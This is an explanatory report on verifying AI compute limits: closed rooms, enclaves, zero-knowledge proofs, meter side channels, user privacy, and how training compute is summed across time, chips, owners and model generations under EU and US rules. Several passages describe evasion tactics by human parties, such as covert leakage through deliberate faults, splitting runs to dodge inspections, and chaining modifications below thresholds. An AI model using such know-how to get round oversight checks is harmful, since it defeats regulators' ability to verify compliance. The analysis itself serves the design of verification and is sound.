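The verifier's cluster has to see the secrets to check them, and it can leak some of them through deliberate faults, as a device at an isolated site can. Suppose the verifier has secretly programmed its cluster to return a wrong verdict if the model has more than 10^12 weights. If the model is that large, the other clusters disagree with the verifier's cluster, so the room releases nothing. The verifier learns from the missing answer that the model exceeds that size, while everyone else sees what looks like a hardware fault.

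Real faults also happen, so the prover can't treat each one as an attack. The system overview suggests a *fault budget*, under which the two sides investigate only when faults exceed an agreed rate. Suppose the room releases one combined verdict a week and the budget is two faults a year. There are 1 + 52 + 1,326 = 1,379 ways to place up to two faults among 52 weeks, so their pattern can convey about 10.4 bits a year. That is enough to convey a rough idea of a model's size, but conveying a 256-bit encryption key would take about 25 years.

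Separate verdicts, like those in the isolated-site example, would leak far more. But with combined verdicts, one accidental fault delays a week's results, and every retry gives the device another chance to send a signal. The overview does not specify what leakage would be acceptable, but says there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the verifier. It also does not specify where the rooms should be. A room in every data center keeps the data on site but gives the prover more places to guard, while a few shared rooms would require moving secrets between buildings.

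### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A TEE can replace the room with a single protected machine. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a small program, check its attestation, send in their balances and receive only the answer. Two states could compare their compute totals with a treaty limit in the same way.

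*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a commercial model in which the developer kept its weights private and the evaluators kept their prompts private. Google didn't want to release the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluators didn't want Google to see their prompts, because a developer could train on them. Both sides sent this data to an Nvidia H100 running in confidential mode on Google's cloud. The prompts came from the unused reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark, and staff of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, assessed the outputs. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

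Each side may also want to hide its code, which makes attestation harder to interpret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, while software checks that those parts call only approved mathematical functions that can't send data out. In the pilot, rewriting Gemini's software to meet this standard would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. AVERI also had to rely on services from Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, to sign and verify the attestation report. The pilot is good evidence that cooperating organizations can work this way, but rivals would need far more independence between the model owner, the cloud provider and the verifier.

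*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing the results of such tests in a public registry, so that users can check that they are using the model that passed. In April 2026, Ansari still rated TEEs as needing research and development to verify workloads on AI chips in detail.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the secrets never reach the verifier's machines. However, *Trusting What You Cannot See* says these proofs require too much computation for commercial services. One system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a single calculation by a model with 81 million weights.

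Checking a random sample of records reduces the computation needed for proofs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one of them with 96% probability. The proof system zkLLM takes 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights, so 3,200 proofs would occupy that GPU for about 30 days, or 30 GPUs for a day. But frontier models are much larger, and zkLLM doesn't reproduce the GPU's rounding. Most such systems also require the prover to publish the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose revealing only the number of layers and the approximate scale.

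| | Closed room | TEE | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prover trusts to keep secrets | Guards, seals and his own check on everything that leaves | The chip's manufacturer, the attested software and the host | The cryptography |
| What the verifier trusts for a true answer | Its own cluster and the recorded hashes | The same manufacturer, software and host | The cryptography and the recorded hashes |
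| Cost | At least three small clusters per room, plus guards and inspectors | Under 5% extra computing, plus legal agreements and code review | 803 seconds for one pass of a medium-sized model |
| Maturity | A design whose parts partly exist | Piloted with a commercial model on one GPU | Demonstrated for inference, but not for full training of large models |

For a regulator and a company in the same country, a TEE is probably good enough and the easiest to arrange. Rival states have more reason to pay for a closed room, because neither has to trust the other's chips. The system overview makes the room its tentative plan A and zero-knowledge proofs its plan B, in case the proofs become efficient enough.

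### When the meter itself leaks

The performance counters that could help a verifier measure a chip's work can also expose the data the chip is processing. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which showed that counter readings can reveal secrets from inside a TEE, because some operations run differently depending on the values they handle. This matters most in a cloud, where customers use confidential virtual machines to keep their data from the company that would read the counters. Nvidia's confidential mode disables the usual tracing tools for the same reason.

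A meter can leak less by reporting rarely and rounding its counts. The chip in the earlier examples performs at most 6.05 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Rounding its weekly count to the nearest 10^18 FLOP leaves about 600 possible values, so each report conveys fewer than 10 bits. Across 10,000 chips, the rounding changes the total by at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP, negligible next to a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The detailed readings would have to stay in protected firmware that the host can't read.

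Rounded weekly counts cannot be used to recognize training, because classifiers work on readings taken over seconds. To recognize training while still protecting trade secrets, a verifier could run the classifier inside the protected firmware or the closed room and release only the result.

### Users' conversations

While companies want to protect trade secrets, civil-liberties advocates worry that governments will use AI safety as a reason to read what people write to chatbots. Gloria Z counts the loss of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail. A limit on training compute doesn't require anyone to read conversations, but checking that a cluster served users might. In the network-tap design of Cankaya and colleagues, the operator has to keep the data behind every hash for as long as the agreement requires, and their working assumption is that this data includes users'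 requests and the model's answers. A company that now deletes conversations after a month might have to keep them for years, during which hackers could steal them or courts could demand them.

Gloria Z replies that privacy and enforcement don't have to conflict, because the software that serves the model can enforce the rule. Every request would pass through the required safety filters and access controls inside a TEE. An auditor would check the attestation and source code without needing to see any conversations. If a filter flagged a request, a second private system would determine how to handle it. Users could prove their age through an outside identity checker without telling the AI company who they are. Auditors could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

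This reply holds only if the attested software can be trusted, which requires, among other things, a complete launch measurement and some way to stop the operator from running a second, unfiltered copy. It also doesn't settle who writes the filters. A government could require one that blocks political criticism, and the TEE would enforce it just as reliably, even if the code were published and people could see the rule.

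Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement action, and they limit verification to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. Shavit accepts that someone could copy a dangerous model and run it undetected on consumer hardware, because preventing this would mean policing what individuals do on their own machines, which he considers ethically unacceptable.

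## How is compute added up when training is split across time, chips and models?

A rule that covers only training efforts above a compute threshold has to define what belongs to one effort. A developer may train a model for three months, release it, and train it further the next year. It may also use several data centers at once, or start from a model that another company trained. These practices are ordinary, but if the rule counts each piece separately, a model can receive far more compute than the threshold while every reported total stays below it.

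### What current rules count

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward that total. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In the United States, a federal executive order used a threshold of 10^26 until its revocation in 2025, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note. California has since adopted the same number in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarizes the bill's definition. New York has also adopted it in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in its amended form on January 1, 2027.

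| | EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Adds fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds reinforcement learning | Yes, except the training of separate reward models | Yes | Yes |
| Adds distillation | Excludes the teacher's training, includes its work generating private data | Doesn't name it | Doesn't name it |

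The original version of New York's frontier AI law covered models above the compute threshold and models distilled from them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment removed the distillation clause, along with a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. California also narrowed its bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, so a model's total compute now determines whether the law covers it.

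The EU guidelines are much more detailed than the American definitions. Under them, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the model trains on synthetic data that the public can't access, the total includes the compute used to generate that data, even the data the developer discards. For example, if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

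Counting the compute used for generation makes a large difference for reinforcement learning, where the model presumably generates private data of this kind. Suppose the developer trains on one attempt in ten. For each weight and each token used in training, generation takes 10 × 2 = 20 FLOP and training takes 6, for a total of 26, more than four times the figure for training alone. New York's definition includes compute for reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers generating the attempts.

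Distillation shows how much can depend on such details. Take a teacher with 10^12 weights, trained with 10^26 FLOP, that writes 10^12 tokens for a student with 10^11 weights:

- Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP
- Generating the data: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total under the EU guidelines: 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer had trained on a public dataset with the same text, only the first line would count. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. The sum excludes the 10^26 FLOP that trained the teacher in both cases, although much of the student's ability may come from the teacher.

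The strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. The student in this example is below that limit if only its own training counts, but well above it if the compute the teacher used to generate text for it counts too. A treaty with a low threshold therefore needs a definition of training compute at least as detailed as the EU's.

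The legal total also differs from what a chip would count. The EU guidelines exclude model evaluations, research experiments that only taught the staff something, and operations that a chip repeats to save memory. A perfect on-chip counter would include all of these, so the developer would have to explain the difference and the verifier would have to check the explanation. The guidelines do make metering easier by counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

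### Over time

A threshold on cumulative compute requires a running balance for each model:

B_k = B_(k−1) + c_k

B_k is the balance at the end of period k, and c_k is the compute added during that period. Suppose a developer puts 4 × 10^24 FLOP into a model in each of three quarters. The balance rises from 4 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, passing the EU threshold halfway through the third quarter. A regulator who looked only at quarterly totals would see 4 × 10^24 FLOP each time, which is below the threshold.

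Each report therefore has to state the opening compute balance and the hash of the starting weights, and both must match the end of the previous report. The balance is tied to the weights, so it shouldn't reset when a calendar year ends, the developer moves to new chips, or the model gets a new name. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the first long stage that gives it general abilities. It counts anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, including after release, as part of the same model.

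The developer has to estimate the total before pre-training begins and monitor it from then on. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The estimate may be off by 30%, so a reported balance of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could mean a true total of 1.04 × 10^25. That tolerance seems reasonable for a notification duty. Under a strict limit, the reports would have to carry forward the upper end of the estimate, because otherwise a developer who always estimated low could exceed the limit by up to 30%.

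Stretching a run over more time also lets a prover use fewer chips, but Shavit finds that this raises the chance of evading inspectors who look for weight snapshots by less than 5%, because a longer run gives them more rounds of inspection. In the earlier example, a run the size of PaLM occupied 988 of an owner's 100,000 chips for 30 days, and 244 inspections a month missed it 10.0% of the time. If the owner spreads the run over 300 days, it occupies only about 99 chips, so each inspection is a tenth as likely to find anything. But the inspectors make 2,440 inspections before the run ends, and they miss it 10.1% of the time.

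This result depends on the limit applying to cumulative compute. Each month of the stretched run adds only a tenth of the compute, so if the limit applied to monthly totals, a snapshot from any month would look like a small, permitted run. The inspectors need a transcript that goes back to the first month to show that the model has passed the threshold.

### Across chips and owners

Chips working on one model usually exchange corrections after every training step, which requires very fast links. Suppose a model has 10^11 weights, at two bytes each, and a step takes ten seconds. Each exchange then moves about 200 gigabytes, an average of 20 gigabytes per second. If each site trains alone for 100 steps and then sends only the net change, the average falls to 0.2 gigabytes per second, and the sites can be far apart.

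In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way, with up to 112 H100s on three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Prime Intellect reported that the chips were computing 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the sites were in the United States. Losing 17% of the time makes a run only about a fifth longer. Less frequent exchanges may also make each operation less useful for training, which those percentages don't measure. The run used less than a hundredth of the compute set by the EU threshold, so it is weak evidence about the losses at that scale.

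Rules can't define a training run as the work done in one building. If three sites each put 4 × 10^24 FLOP into the same model, its training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU guidelines handle this correctly, because their formula multiplies chips, time, speed and utilization regardless of location, and the developer adds up the results for periods with different numbers of chips. A verifier could look for such runs by comparing hashes of the weights, which are identical across sites right after each exchange. Matching hashes are good evidence of a shared run, but a prover could make them differ by storing the weights slightly differently at each site, so a mismatch is little evidence against one.

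Several owners may also pool their chips, and then someone has to be responsible for the total compute. New York's law defines a "person" to include joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert", so ten companies that deliberately train one model together can count as a single developer. The European Commission decides case by case, but would usually hold the coordinator of a consortium responsible, or sometimes the consortium itself. Neither approach helps much if the companies deny that they are working together.

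Pooling also weakens inspections that look at one owner at a time. Suppose the PaLM-sized run lasts 30 days and is split among ten owners, who each have 100,000 chips and contribute about 99 of them. A verifier who makes 244 inspections at one owner has about a 20% chance of finding the run, compared with 90% if that owner did all the work. Making 244 inspections at every owner restores the 90% chance but takes ten times as many inspections. This is why Shavit's international scheme treats all owners as one.

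New York's definition of a person covers only nongovernmental bodies, so governments need a separate rule. A treaty would have to make each state responsible for all chips under its control. If two states trained a model together, both would have to report the total compute. Otherwise, each could report only 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Across generations of models

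Suppose a base model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A first successor starts from its weights and adds 3 × 10^24, and a second successor starts from the first and adds 2 × 10^24. Each stage uses less than 10^25 FLOP, but the total for the last model is 1.1 × 10^25.

| Stage | FLOP added | Running total | A third of the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | – |
| First successor | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
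| Second successor | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |

If one company does all three stages, the EU guidelines treat them as a single model, and the company has to notify the Commission. The American laws would treat a chain ten times as large the same way, since they add the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

The result changes if three companies each do one stage. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version only if it changes the model significantly. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The second company's 3 × 10^24 FLOP is more than a third of the original 6 × 10^24, so it becomes the provider of a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The third company adds less than a third of 9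 × 10^24, so by this test it isn't a provider. The final model is over the threshold, but no company has a duty to report it.

The test is only indicative, so the European Commission could still decide that the third company's change was significant. The Commission uses a fraction because the same amount of additional data takes more compute on a larger model, and a fixed number would therefore treat large and small models unequally. Its *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold spares most companies that adapt existing models.

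For the largest models, though, a third is a lot of compute. A company that modified a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly as much as xAI's Grok 4, could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP without reaching the one-third threshold. That is 16 times the EU's threshold for a whole model. Repeated modifications also compound, so if four companies in turn each add just under a third of the compute used so far, the total grows by a factor of about (4/3)^4, or 3.2.

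New York's law has a similar gap because it applies to a developer who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. In the larger version of the example, the third company used only 2 × 10^25 itself, so it seems to fall outside the definition unless the three acted in concert. Under SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to the California State Assembly. The bill would have covered large modifications of the biggest models, but not this chain, because the chain's base model would not have been a covered model.

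### A ledger for models

Records kept by chip can't settle these cases, and neither can licenses tied to a chip. Adding up the counters on an owner's chips shows their total compute, but not how it was divided among models. If the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the owner may have trained one model above the EU threshold or eleven models of 10^24 each. In the three-company example, the stages ran on different chips, perhaps years apart, and the owner of the last set of chips has no record of what the first set computed.

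The rule needs a second set of accounts, organized by model lineage. Each entry would describe one stage of training:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the starting and final weights | Connect the stage to the ones before and after it |
| Type of stage | Separates training from merging, distillation and mere changes of format |
| Compute added, including generated data | Supplies the number to add |
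| References to chip reports | Show which chips did the work, and prevent a developer from using the same chip-hours to explain two stages |
| Developers and chip owners | Identify who is responsible, including in pooled runs |
| Teacher models and sources of synthetic data | Record descent that the weights don't show |

The total for a model m is then

C(m) = sum of c_e for every stage e in E(m)

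where E(m) contains each stage that m descends from, once. The word "once" matters when models branch and merge. Suppose two teams start from the base model in the example and add 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP separately. Their models have balances of 9 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24, and neither should count toward the other. If somebody now merges them, adding the two balances gives 1.7 × 10^25, but this counts the base model twice. Counting each stage once gives 1.1 × 10^25. The EU guidelines require a developer to include the compute behind merged weights, but leave open what happens when the merged models share an ancestor. A ledger that stored only balances couldn't correct the double counting, so it has to keep the individual stages.

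EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training process and computing resources and to give regulators the documents on request, although some open-source developers are exempt. But a company that modifies a model has to document only its own changes, so if several companies modify a model in turn, its history is spread across their files. A ledger would link these files using hashes of the models' weights. Regulators would still need the methods described earlier to check that each model descends from the one named as its parent.

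The ledger also needs a rule for models whose training compute is unknown, such as a downloaded model whose developer never published the figure. Under the EU guidelines, a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute should use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, the second company would become a provider after adding 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it didn't know the base model's training compute, and after adding 2 × 10^24 if it did. A default that is likely stricter than the limit based on the true figure gives companies a reason to ask for that figure. A ledger could do the same by assigning a high balance to any parent model without a record.

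Distillation is harder to account for, because a student's weights don't come from its teacher's. Adding the teacher's full training compute to every student's total would put even very small models above the threshold. New York's original clause avoided this by treating distilled models as a separate category. But so much public text now comes from AI models that a strict version of the clause could cover nearly every new model. A workable rule might cover students only when the developer deliberately used a covered model to generate the training data. The developer could record this in the ledger as a separate kind of link.

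### Does the sum still measure what matters?

The main objection to adding up compute is that it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. As researchers find better designs and training methods, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the requirement halved every year, for example, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would by then miss models as capable as those it was written for. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favor a global limit on training, concede that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

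Defenders reply that compute is still the best first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A capability test needs a finished or partly trained model, and Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that such tests can't find dangers nobody has thought of. They would instead use tests to adjust the threshold, with an expert panel lowering it whenever a model matches earlier models' performance with less compute. They admit that tests are still imprecise and that the threshold would need a substantial safety margin.

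The EU has built in several such corrections. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The guidelines also exclude models that do only one narrow task, such as predicting the weather, however much compute their training used.

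These corrections can raise or lower the threshold. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, the threshold may have to rise to keep covering only them. A rule meant to prevent a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient. The objection is much stronger against this kind of rule.

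Lowering a threshold also makes verification harder, since smaller runs take more inspections to catch. The ledger would have to include runs well below the current limit from the start, because a base model that seems unimportant now may need a recorded balance after the next revision. The defenders' reply seems good enough for a domestic law that mainly triggers reports and safety tests, since a regulator can correct a misclassified model individually. It is weaker for a treaty with a hard limit, because the parties would have to agree on every reduction and then verify smaller runs than the system was built to find.
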